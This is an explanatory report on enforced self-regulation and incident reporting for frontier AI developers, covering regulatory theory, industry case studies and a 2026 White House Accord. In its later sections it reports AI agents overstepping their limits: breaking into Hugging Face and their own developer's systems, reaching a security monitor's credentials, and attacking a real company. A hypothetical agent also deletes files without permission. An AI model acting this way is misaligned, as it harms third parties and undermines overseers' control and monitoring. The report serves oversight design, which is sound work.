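# Industry self-regulation under a regulator: how AI companies can report and fix their own safety problems

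## How self-regulation under a regulator works

In self-regulation, companies set and apply rules for their own conduct, alone or as an industry. In enforced self-regulation, each company still writes and applies its own rules, but a public regulator approves them, checks them and punishes breaches. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information or changes from a company, which excludes advisory bodies and task forces without that power. Mine inspectors, aviation authorities and drug agencies have worked with partial versions of enforced self-regulation for decades. It now matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold), because governments have begun to base binding rules on safety policies that these companies first wrote voluntarily.

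The arrangement addresses a gap in information. A company knows the most about its own product's faults, while the regulator, which has the public duty to prevent harm, sees the product only occasionally. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) described an Australian drug factory whose American parent company sent inspectors, usually three, for over a week twice a year without warning. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew beforehand. Company inspectors could also run tests that government inspectors had no legal authority to run. One quality manager, for example, slipped under-strength samples into his laboratory's work to see whether the staff would catch them. Employees also talked more openly to company inspectors. An executive told Braithwaite that his firm instructed its officers to answer only the questions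 that government inspectors asked, whereas the firm's own compliance staff could ask anyone anything.

A company may know about a fault and still be unwilling to fix it. Braithwaite thought that a voluntary programme would stop violations that lose the company money or make no difference to its finances, and a few that are profitable in the short term, but that managers would commonly ignore advice that went further. So the scheme has to use what the company knows without relying on its willingness to act.

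### Who writes, who checks, who punishes

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | The company or its industry body | The company, its industry body or an auditor they choose | The company or industry body, if anyone |
| Enforced self-regulation | The company, with the regulator's approval | An internal compliance group, which the regulator audits | The company disciplines staff; the regulator prosecutes |
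| Management-based regulation | The state sets criteria for planning; the company writes the plan | The company keeps records; the regulator or an outside auditor reviews them | The regulator, for failing to plan and under some laws for failing to follow the plan |
| Direct rules | The state | State inspectors | The regulator and the courts |

Real schemes don't fit neatly into these categories. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, places them on two scales: how independent they are of government and how much legal force they have. A code of practice, for instance, may have intermediate legal force, binding a company unless it can show that other conduct met the goal equally well.

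Frontier AI is a clear case of voluntary self-regulation. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, documents that set out how they plan to test, monitor and control their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The report also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy of the model. While the frameworks are voluntary, each company alone decides what its own contains, and they differ on important points. Companies test at different intervals and set their danger thresholds differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some commit to deleting a model's weights, while others commit only to pausing development.

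Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, use the term "management-based regulation" for an approach in which the state requires a company to plan how to meet a public goal but leaves the content of the plan largely to the company. American meat and poultry plants, for example, must identify where contamination could enter, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records. They do not need advance approval of their plans, but inspectors can later find a plan inadequate. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to carry them out. Coglianese and Lazer treat enforced self-regulation as closely related to management-based regulation. For someone designing a scheme, the practical differences are whether the regulator approves the company's rules beforehand and whether breaking them is an offence.

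Direct rules come in two types. A technology rule prescribes equipment or steps, and it suits an industry whose firms operate alike and whose methods change slowly. A performance rule prescribes a result, such as a maximum level of emissions, and it works when the regulator can measure that result at reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest theoretical case for regulating firms' planning instead when firms differ from one another or change quickly, and results are hard to measure. Frontier AI seems to fit that description fairly well, because developers change their methods within months and nobody can measure the chance that an AI agent will escape its controls. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that if the regulator cannot make firms take the public goal seriously in their planning, the firms will probably not implement the costly parts of their plans.

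AI law has already moved partly beyond the voluntary arrangements in the table. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that company frameworks have informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. Under a further-reaching proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a developer would submit a structured argument that a planned training run is acceptably safe. Regulators might eventually approve such runs in advance, as they do rocket launches.

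### Braithwaite's proposal of 1982

Braithwaite's scheme legally requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances. Citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment before the agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The legislature limits bargaining between companies and the agency by setting minimum standards that every company's rules must meet. For coal mines, Braithwaite suggested, the legislature could tell the agency to approve rules so as to halve deaths and injuries by a given year.

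The company then sets up and pays for an internal compliance group, which inspects operations, directs managers to correct violations and recommends discipline for those responsible. Government inspectors mainly audit whether the group is independent, efficient and tough, and make occasional spot checks of their own to see whether it misses violations. Firms too small to afford such a group remain under ordinary government inspection.

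The design depends on the compliance director's duty to tell the agency whenever management overrules the compliance group. A director who fails to do so commits a crime. Braithwaite added that directors could sign a quarterly declaration that the company had either corrected or reported every violation the group had found. The duty makes it riskier for a manager to ignore a problem. Allied Chemical made about $600,000 a year from the pesticide Kepone and paid almost $30 million after its unlawful discharges into the James River. Its chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite had little doubt that the company would have acted if a compliance group had told top management about the problem and threatened to go to the agency.

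Breaking the approved rules is itself an offence, even though a private company wrote them. American mining law already worked this way in part. A court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for failing to follow a roof-support plan that the Labor Department had approved. The roof had fallen, killing one miner and injuring another.

If the agency reads every internal report, the compliance group will write for the agency and stop being frank with management. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted that argument from drug companies in the late 1970s and chose not to request the findings of their internal quality units. Braithwaite proposed keeping routine reports private only as long as management follows the compliance group's advice. Under his proposal, the agency could still prosecute an uncorrected violation that it discovered by itself.

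Readers of his drafts worried most about the group's independence, and he conceded that no structure could guarantee it. Some arrangements help. In several American drug companies, only the president could overrule the quality director on a batch of product, and had to do so in writing, which few presidents would risk for one batch. In larger firms, the head of compliance rather than the local chief executive should hire, fire and set bonuses for compliance staff. These safeguards would be under more pressure at an AI company, where the decision at stake may be a whole model release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* summarises the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's argument that frontier developers should have internal audit functions because pausing development costs so much that companies have a strong incentive to comply only on the surface.

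Two other objections apply to AI. The first is that company lawyers will write loopholes into the rules. Braithwaite admitted that he had no satisfactory answer to this, only a strong suspicion that short rules for one firm are no easier to evade than long rules for everyone. The second is that approving the rules takes staff. Mine officials told him that they cleared most plans in a couple of working days, but that unusual ones could take up to thirty. A frontier developer's safety rules would surely be among the unusual ones, and checking them requires people who understand the models.

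### The enforcement pyramid

Braithwaite's article left open how hard the agency should push a company that falls short. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator starts at the base, with persuasion. If the company does not comply, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the licence or shuts the plant temporarily, and finally revokes the licence permanently. Once the company complies, the regulator returns to milder measures. The pyramid narrows towards the top because harsher sanctions should be used less often. Most cases end with persuasion because everyone can see that harsher sanctions could follow.

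Much of an enforcement pyramid's effect comes from its middle levels. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly use it for an ordinary offence, and the station knows this. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls such a gap between warnings and the ultimate sanction a "broken pyramid". He contrasts it with Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007, under which the regulator can issue compliance notices, obtain written undertakings, seek prohibition orders and demand fixed payments before a case reaches a criminal court. Gradual escalation also discourages stalling. A company that expects to negotiate saves money by waiting and may win a concession, unless delay brings heavier penalties and more frequent inspections. For an AI developer, the middle levels might include a compliance notice, a daily fine and an order to switch off one feature,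 and the top level might be withdrawal of the model from the market.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid, this one for whole industries. The state first offers self-regulation. If the industry abuses it, the state moves to enforced self-regulation, then to direct rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and finally to direct rules with automatic punishment. On this view, an industry gets enforced self-regulation when its voluntary promises have not been enough, and the prospect of stricter regulation gives it a reason to make the scheme work.

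Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, point out that a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of the enforcement pyramid when a risk is potentially catastrophic. They add that harsh sanctions can damage the relationship on which persuasion depends, and that competition often influences a company's behaviour more than its regulator does. All three points apply to frontier AI, especially the first. A regulator that learns of a model escaping its operator's control should not have to begin with advice, so the law needs to let it start partway up the pyramid.

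### From a fault to a verified repair

The everyday work of such a scheme has five steps: find the problem, report it, plan the repair, carry it out and verify that it worked. Food plants already follow most of this sequence. Coglianese and Lazer explain that when a reading goes over its limit, the plant must identify and remove the cause, bring the process back under control, prevent a recurrence and keep the affected food off the market.

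A hypothetical case shows how these steps could work in AI. A frontier developer sells a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on customers' computers. The agent must ask permission before it deletes anything outside the project folder. On long jobs, the product shortens the agent's earlier instructions to save space, and the shortened version sometimes leaves out this rule.

**Find.** An engineer reading logs from the company's own offices sees that the agent deleted a colleague's folder without asking. A backup restores the folder. She reruns the job forty times, and the limit disappears in three of the runs.

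**Report.** The company sends the regulator a self-report, its own account of a safety problem it has found. The law may require this, or the company may volunteer it. The company gives dates, product versions and the three failures in forty, and says it does not yet know whether customers have lost files. Some schemes offer a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for a company that reports and repairs a problem under stated conditions. How the regulator receives the report also matters. In 1979 the drug company SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays, notified the Food and Drug Administration and recalled 1.2 million bottles. Its executives told Braithwaite they felt discouraged when the government's press release gave the impression that the agency had found the problem and forced the recall.

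**Plan.** The company writes a remediation plan, a commitment to correct the problem and its cause, with deadlines, responsible people and tests of success. For example, the company could commit to disabling deletion on long jobs within two days and, within three weeks, moving the limit from the agent's instructions to the computer's file permissions, where condensing the text cannot remove it. A named manager would be in charge, and the test would be 5,000 long jobs without an unapproved deletion. A promise to "improve how the agent retains instructions" would be too vague.

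**Repair.** The engineers make the change and discover that some customers run an older version, which needs a separate update. The company tells the regulator and extends the plan to cover that version.

**Verify.** The regulator runs the test on the version customers have, using long jobs the company has not seen. It could also rely on an independent audit, in which outsiders examine the company's safety claims, though the company may still pay them. If the agent deletes a file without permission, the company goes back to its plan and the regulator considers the next level of the pyramid.

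Under Braithwaite's 1982 rules, the agency might never have learned of this fault, because the company found it and management agreed to fix it. That protects frankness inside the company, but other developers whose agents condense instructions in the same way would not learn of the fault either. A regulator that wants to warn them must require companies to report more than Braithwaite's rules do.

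### Incidents, near misses, weaknesses and breaches

Small changes to the case would change what there is to report. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or breached a safety limit, though each law has its own definition of a reportable incident. Deleting the folder counts as an incident, even though there was a backup, because the agent acted without the permission it needed. If the agent had announced that it was about to delete the folder and the colleague had stopped it in time, the company would have had a near miss, which is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If the engineer had found the fault by reading the code that condenses instructions, before any agent had acted on it, the fault would have been a weakness that had not yet caused an event.

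A breach is a failure to follow a rule, and it can occur with or without any of these. If the developer's approved rules require tests on long jobs before every release and a manager skips them to meet a launch date, that is a breach even if the agent never deletes anything. The incident could also happen after the company had run every required test. A regulator can base its response to a breach on whether the company has fixed it. Braithwaite found that American mine inspectors did this with the hazard book, which a designated miner filled in before each shift. They cited the company for a recorded violation that was still there and ignored one that the company had already fixed.

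## When self-regulation works and when it fails

Policymakers have to decide how much of the work to entrust to companies. Self-regulation has a mixed record in older industries. American nuclear operators seem to have made one another's plants safer after 1979, but American chemical companies that joined a safety programme cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it. Five features of an industry explain much of the difference, and officials can examine each of them before choosing a scheme.

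| Question | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Do companies suffer from each other's accidents? | Whether rivals lost customers, permits or insurance after one company's accident, or gained business from it |
| Can members see and punish poor conduct? | Whether members inspect one another, and whether the industry body has ever exposed, fined or expelled anyone |
| Can a company leave without cost? | What a company would lose on the day it left: a licence, insurance, customers or legal protection |
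| Is there a credible threat of state action? | Which agency could act, under which law, and when it last did so |
| Can outsiders measure results? | A published figure that every company reports in the same way and that would show a decline |

An industry often begins to regulate itself when the public blames all its members for what one of them did. The policy researcher Jennifer Nash observed that American trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and officials regarded as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. Companies therefore have a motive to set up a scheme, but each has a much weaker motive to carry it out, because a company that skips the expensive parts still benefits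 from the industry's better reputation.

King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that economists expect two problems with self-regulation. Companies with poor records may join to hide among the good ones (adverse selection), and members may adopt the code on paper without doing the work (moral hazard). Membership can also protect a company after an accident, because the company can cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. These tactics work only while outsiders cannot tell which members perform well, so measuring performance is very important. The other remedy is coercion. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution* notes that most firms may comply voluntarily only if somebody forces the minority of free riders to comply too.

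Some scholars expect a voluntary scheme to improve its members' conduct even when nobody can punish them, because chief executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, managers absorb the values written into a code, and companies copy methods that save them money. Researchers were able to test this in the chemical industry.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body of the American chemical industry, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people a few years earlier. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so companies suffered from each other's accidents.

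The rest of the design was weak. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices, but the codes prescribed activities and left results to the company. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. Antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could agree to impose on each other. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

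King and Lenox (2000) could test the results because American law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They matched those reports with data on plant size for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each line of business and each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. This let them compare a company with others doing similar work, instead of penalising it for making a dirty product.

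Companies with worse scores for their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme, as adverse selection would predict. Members then improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. The difference was small, at 0.045 points a year on the relative score, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of those yearly changes. After 1990, the yearly rate of emissions reduction also rose less among members (about 2 percentage points) than among non-members (about 11 points).

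King and Lenox rated their finding that members did worse as weakly supported. When they compared each company with its own past, the estimate stayed negative but they could no longer distinguish it from zero. That test has little power, because it can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress on toxic emissions. Emissions across the industry still fell by almost half in those years, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing outside attention to companies that had not joined.

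A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It dealt better with the problem that firms choose whether to join by using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. Scholars still disagree about voluntary environmental programmes in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe one camp that finds them quite effective and another that finds them useless or harmful, "with equal conviction".

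The programme seems to have affected accidents differently from pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated in another 2013 article, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, that it cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. That would fit Braithwaite's expectation that voluntary programmes stop the violations that lose a company money. For AI, it suggests that developers will work hardest on faults that embarrass them or drive customers away, and less hard on risks that fall mainly on others.

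The association eventually tightened the scheme. In 2002 Terry Yosie, who spoke for the programme, answered its critics by pointing to a modernised management system and a new security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that every participant needed independent certification from 2005. The industry therefore took more than fifteen years to adopt a safeguard it could have had from the start. The evidence from the 1990s predates that change.

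### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Its inspectors, some of them on loan from other operators, visit each plant and grade it, and chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a company that left would have trouble insuring its reactors.

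The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' shared risk, since another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Peer pressure contributed to this, but so did the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered the plant to shut down.

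He pointed to two other differences from the chemical industry. There were fewer operators, and government regulation limited competition between them. In most places at that time, state commissions set electricity prices and each company had its own territory, so an operator that helped another fix a cooling pump did not lose customers by doing so.

The evidence for INPO comes from a weaker study design than the evidence against Responsible Care. Rees examined one institute in depth and had no reactors outside it for comparison. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so his study can't separate INPO's share of the improvement from the regulator's. The case supports the narrower conclusion that an industry body can get frank information and use it effectively when a regulator backs it, members need to stay in it, and rivals have little to gain from each other's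 problems.

### Voluntary supervision of investment banks

Supervision by a regulator isn't enough if the company can withdraw from it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, offered to let the largest investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerage arms needed, if their parent companies let the SEC supervise the whole group. The banks expected to hold less capital by using their own models. They also wanted a group-wide supervisor because the European Union was about to require one for any large financial group operating there. No American law gave the SEC authority over the parent companies, so its supervision depended on their consent.

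Five independent investment banks joined the programme: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. JPMorgan Chase rescued Bear Stearns in March 2008 with the Federal Reserve's help. By the end of September, Lehman had gone bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme on 26 September. He said the previous six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work", and that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme from the start.

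The SEC's inspector general published a report on Bear Stearns that month. SEC staff had noticed the bank's heavy concentration in mortgage securities and its high borrowing, but had not made it reduce either. Bear Stearns also met its capital requirement until it collapsed. It failed because lenders stopped lending to it and it ran out of cash. Outsiders could check the bank's capital, but that figure, which came partly from the bank's own models, did not capture this risk.

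Cox's verdict is stronger than the case supports. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, failed in the same week under a supervisor with full legal powers, and nobody knows whether compulsory supervision would have saved Bear Stearns. The programme also wasn't pure self-regulation, because public officials did the supervising. It does show a drawback of letting companies leave a programme when they choose, since a supervisor who fears that a company will leave has good reason to keep asking politely instead of insisting.

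### Which companies keep their promises

All three cases concern whole industries. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines individual plants. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, to study which plants improved their compliance after committing to self-regulation.

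Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of a company's willingness to do right, but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

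One way to reconcile the seemingly contradictory findings on surveillance and threats is that regular inspection helps managers who already want to comply, because they can tell their colleagues that somebody will check, while an ultimatum brings in companies that only want the regulator to go away. Plants chose whether to commit, so unrecorded differences between them could explain part of the pattern. Still, the pattern suggests that policymakers should keep inspecting after companies sign, include their competitors, and look at a company's record before relying on its promise. The threat of state action works best here as a standing power that officials do not need to mention at the signing.

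### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now uses for AI. According to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. The agreement fills one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms, under which each company commits to four layers of oversight:

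1. **Controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
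3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm independently assesses the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and share good practice. The text's only statement on future legislation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

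These layers resemble Braithwaite's model, in which a board committee sits above an internal compliance group. His model also requires a director to go to the regulator when management overrules the group, but the Accord has no such requirement, and reports stop at the board committee. In a commentary for Delo, the researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin point out that the Accord doesn't require regulators to be notified and sets no deadline for reporting. They add that no federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed such laws.

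The Accord has no legal force. When asked whether it was binding in any way, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Zuckerberg called the agreement a start. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own.

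A timetable followed two months later. On 3 December 2026 administration officials met the six companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and the White House announced these dates, which appear in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
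| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

Dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. The standards are also internal, so two companies may mean different things by an adequate control. Like the codes of Responsible Care, the Accord commits companies to activities, and it contains no figure for judging whether a company's models have become safer. It does improve on the chemical programme by including outside auditors from the start.

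### The five questions applied to frontier AI

AI companies suffer from each other's accidents to some extent. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Since then Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, and members of Congress have proposed mandatory safeguards for the whole industry, Common Dreams reports. But a developer that pauses after an accident may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas an electricity company in the 1980s could hardly take over its neighbour's territory. King and Lenox also point out that a fishing community has to deal with overfishing itself to protect its fish, but an industry that shares only a reputation can protect it by improving the public's impression. AI companies that want to keep the public's trust therefore won't necessarily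 make their systems safer.

The Accord's signatories have little power to see or punish poor conduct, since they have agreed to meet but not to inspect each other, and they cannot expel anyone. Commercial secrecy is a greater obstacle here than it was for reactor operators, because a thorough inspection of a rival's model would reveal much of what makes it valuable. Six signatories can watch each other more easily than the roughly 180 members of the chemical association could, and one of the six, Nvidia, is in the group mainly as a supplier of chips. Competitors outside the group remain a problem. Representatives of Microsoft attended the White House meeting, but the company did not sign, and no Chinese developer has even a moral obligation to follow the agreement.

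A company that left the Accord would face bad headlines and perhaps an angry president, but it would lose no licence, insurance or legal protection. The investment banks at least gave up something of value when they left the SEC's programme. A government that wants to keep participation voluntary could give companies more reason to stay by buying AI services only from those that take part, or by asking insurers to require participation, as the nuclear insurer does.

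The threat of state action is harder to judge because Washington has sent mixed signals. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". But the task force is not a regulator, and Lee and Hedlin note that federal bills on incident reporting and on oversight of advanced models have stalled in Congress. ABP Live quotes Trump praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and he rejects calls to slow AI development because he sees it as a race with China. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that ignoring the Accord carries little federal risk for now. Binding rules in the European Union, California and New York give officials there more leverage, and another accident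 could quickly change attitudes in Washington. Nuclear operators faced a clearer threat because their regulator already had the power to close their plants.

Outsiders' greatest disadvantage is in measurement. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because the law already required every large plant to report the same chemicals to a public register. There is no such national register for AI incidents. Common Dreams cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI are investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them. Without a shared standard for what counts as an incident, nobody can tell whether such a number reflects dangerous models, careful searching or a broad definition.

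The federal government's own testing adds less than it could. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the government had kept the framework confidential. Critics she quotes fear that this gives some companies a head start. On 9 September, advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework, in a letter released by ARI as *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The main federal centre for testing AI is also short of money. According to Lee and Hedlin, its yearly budget is $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million, though American companies released 59 notable models in 2025 and British companies released one.

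Judging by these answers, frontier AI looks more like the chemical industry in 1990 than nuclear power after Three Mile Island. The few large companies have a reason to cooperate, but no outsider both knows enough to catch a false claim and has the power to act on it. King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs such "informed outsiders". The cheapest remedy is probably a common incident register, since it would help the regulator, the auditors and the public. An AI regulator that could punish companies severely but lacked this information would be in the same position as the SEC with Bear Stearns, relying on a figure that showed no sign of trouble.

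### Private governance and the pressure of competition

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thinks private bodies could supply much of this expertise. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government authorise and oversee private organisations that certify frontier developers. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

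The proposal has advantages under the conditions above. A private certifier can pay for scarce specialists and revise its standards within weeks, while an agency may need years to write a rule. Developers who leave would lose their legal protection, whereas leaving Responsible Care or the Accord has little consequence. Developers also join to gain a benefit, without the explicit threat that was associated with weaker follow-through in Short and Toffel's data.

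Critics can object that certifiers would compete for developers' fees by going easy on them. Ball answers that government officials could withdraw authorisation from a lax certifier, whose clients would then stand to lose their protection. This works only if officials can recognise laxity, which requires the same staff and data that private governance is supposed to spare them. The Boeing 737 MAX, parts of which were approved by Boeing's own employees on the aviation regulator's behalf, shows the danger when officials can't. Critics can also object that the threat of lawsuits makes developers more careful, and that protection from lawsuits would weaken this incentive. The proposal partly meets this objection because the protection covers misuse by customers, and a developer could still be sued if its own agent broke into somebody's network without instructions.

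A broader objection to every voluntary arrangement is that competition tempts developers to break their promises. Suppose two developers each promise three months of extra testing before a release. Both might prefer that everyone test, but either would gain customers by releasing first, and each knows the other is tempted. The promise is most likely to fail when keeping it would lose a developer the most business, which may also be when the model is most dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

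The clause has a serious defence. If a dangerous capability is already on the market, one company's restraint may protect nobody and send business to the least careful developer. OpenAI also said it would first assess whether such a change meaningfully raised the overall risk, and would announce the change publicly. But if every company adopted a similar clause, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for the others, and each could truthfully say it had followed its own policy.

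Defenders of voluntary commitments have two stronger arguments. The first is that competition sometimes rewards safety, as it may have done in preventing accidents at chemical plants. A business that lets an AI agent work on its servers has good reason to prefer one that stays within its limits. The second is that a joint promise puts each company at less of a disadvantage than a promise it makes alone, because its rivals accept the same delay. The White House Accord benefits somewhat from this, since all its signatories committed at once. But a joint promise helps only while each company can confirm that the others are keeping it, and it doesn't bind rivals that never signed.

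Competitive pressure is therefore more an argument for dividing the work between the law and companies than an argument against using companies' own rules. If the law set minimum standards, as Braithwaite proposed, and left the detailed rules to companies, a developer could still change its testing methods every month as its models changed. But it could not drop below the minimum even if a rival did, and any rival that sold its models in the same country would have to meet the minimum too.

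## How AI companies find their own safety problems

In 2026 AI developers sometimes took months to notice that their agents had broken into other people's systems or sent them false information. On 16 October 2026 the US National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten practices for managing such incidents. The practices are mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies based them on NIST's existing guide to cybersecurity incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

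The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that such an action counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys commands a criminal has hidden in a web page. An engineer who finds an agent where it shouldn't be will rarely know at first whether an attacker directed it there, so a company should record both kinds of event and classify them later.

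### What a company needs in place

Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, advises organisations to assume that incidents are inevitable and to strengthen detection accordingly. The American agencies similarly expect agents to frequently find and exploit gaps in their controls.

**Limits.** The agencies ask operators to define each agent's scope of action and security boundary, because staff can't otherwise tell when an agent has exceeded them. A coding agent, for example, might be allowed to change files in one project folder but forbidden to delete files anywhere else or connect to the internet. The operator should then give the agent only the access its task requires and route its network traffic through a gateway that staff monitor.

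In some of its 2026 tests, Anthropic had Claude models attempt hacking exercises against fictional targets and told the models they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and none of the prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise. One model attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment.

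The company needs logs that the agent cannot change, because agents may well gain access to the systems that monitor them. While OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face in July, they also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agencies recommend time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did, which tools it used and what reasoning it wrote down.

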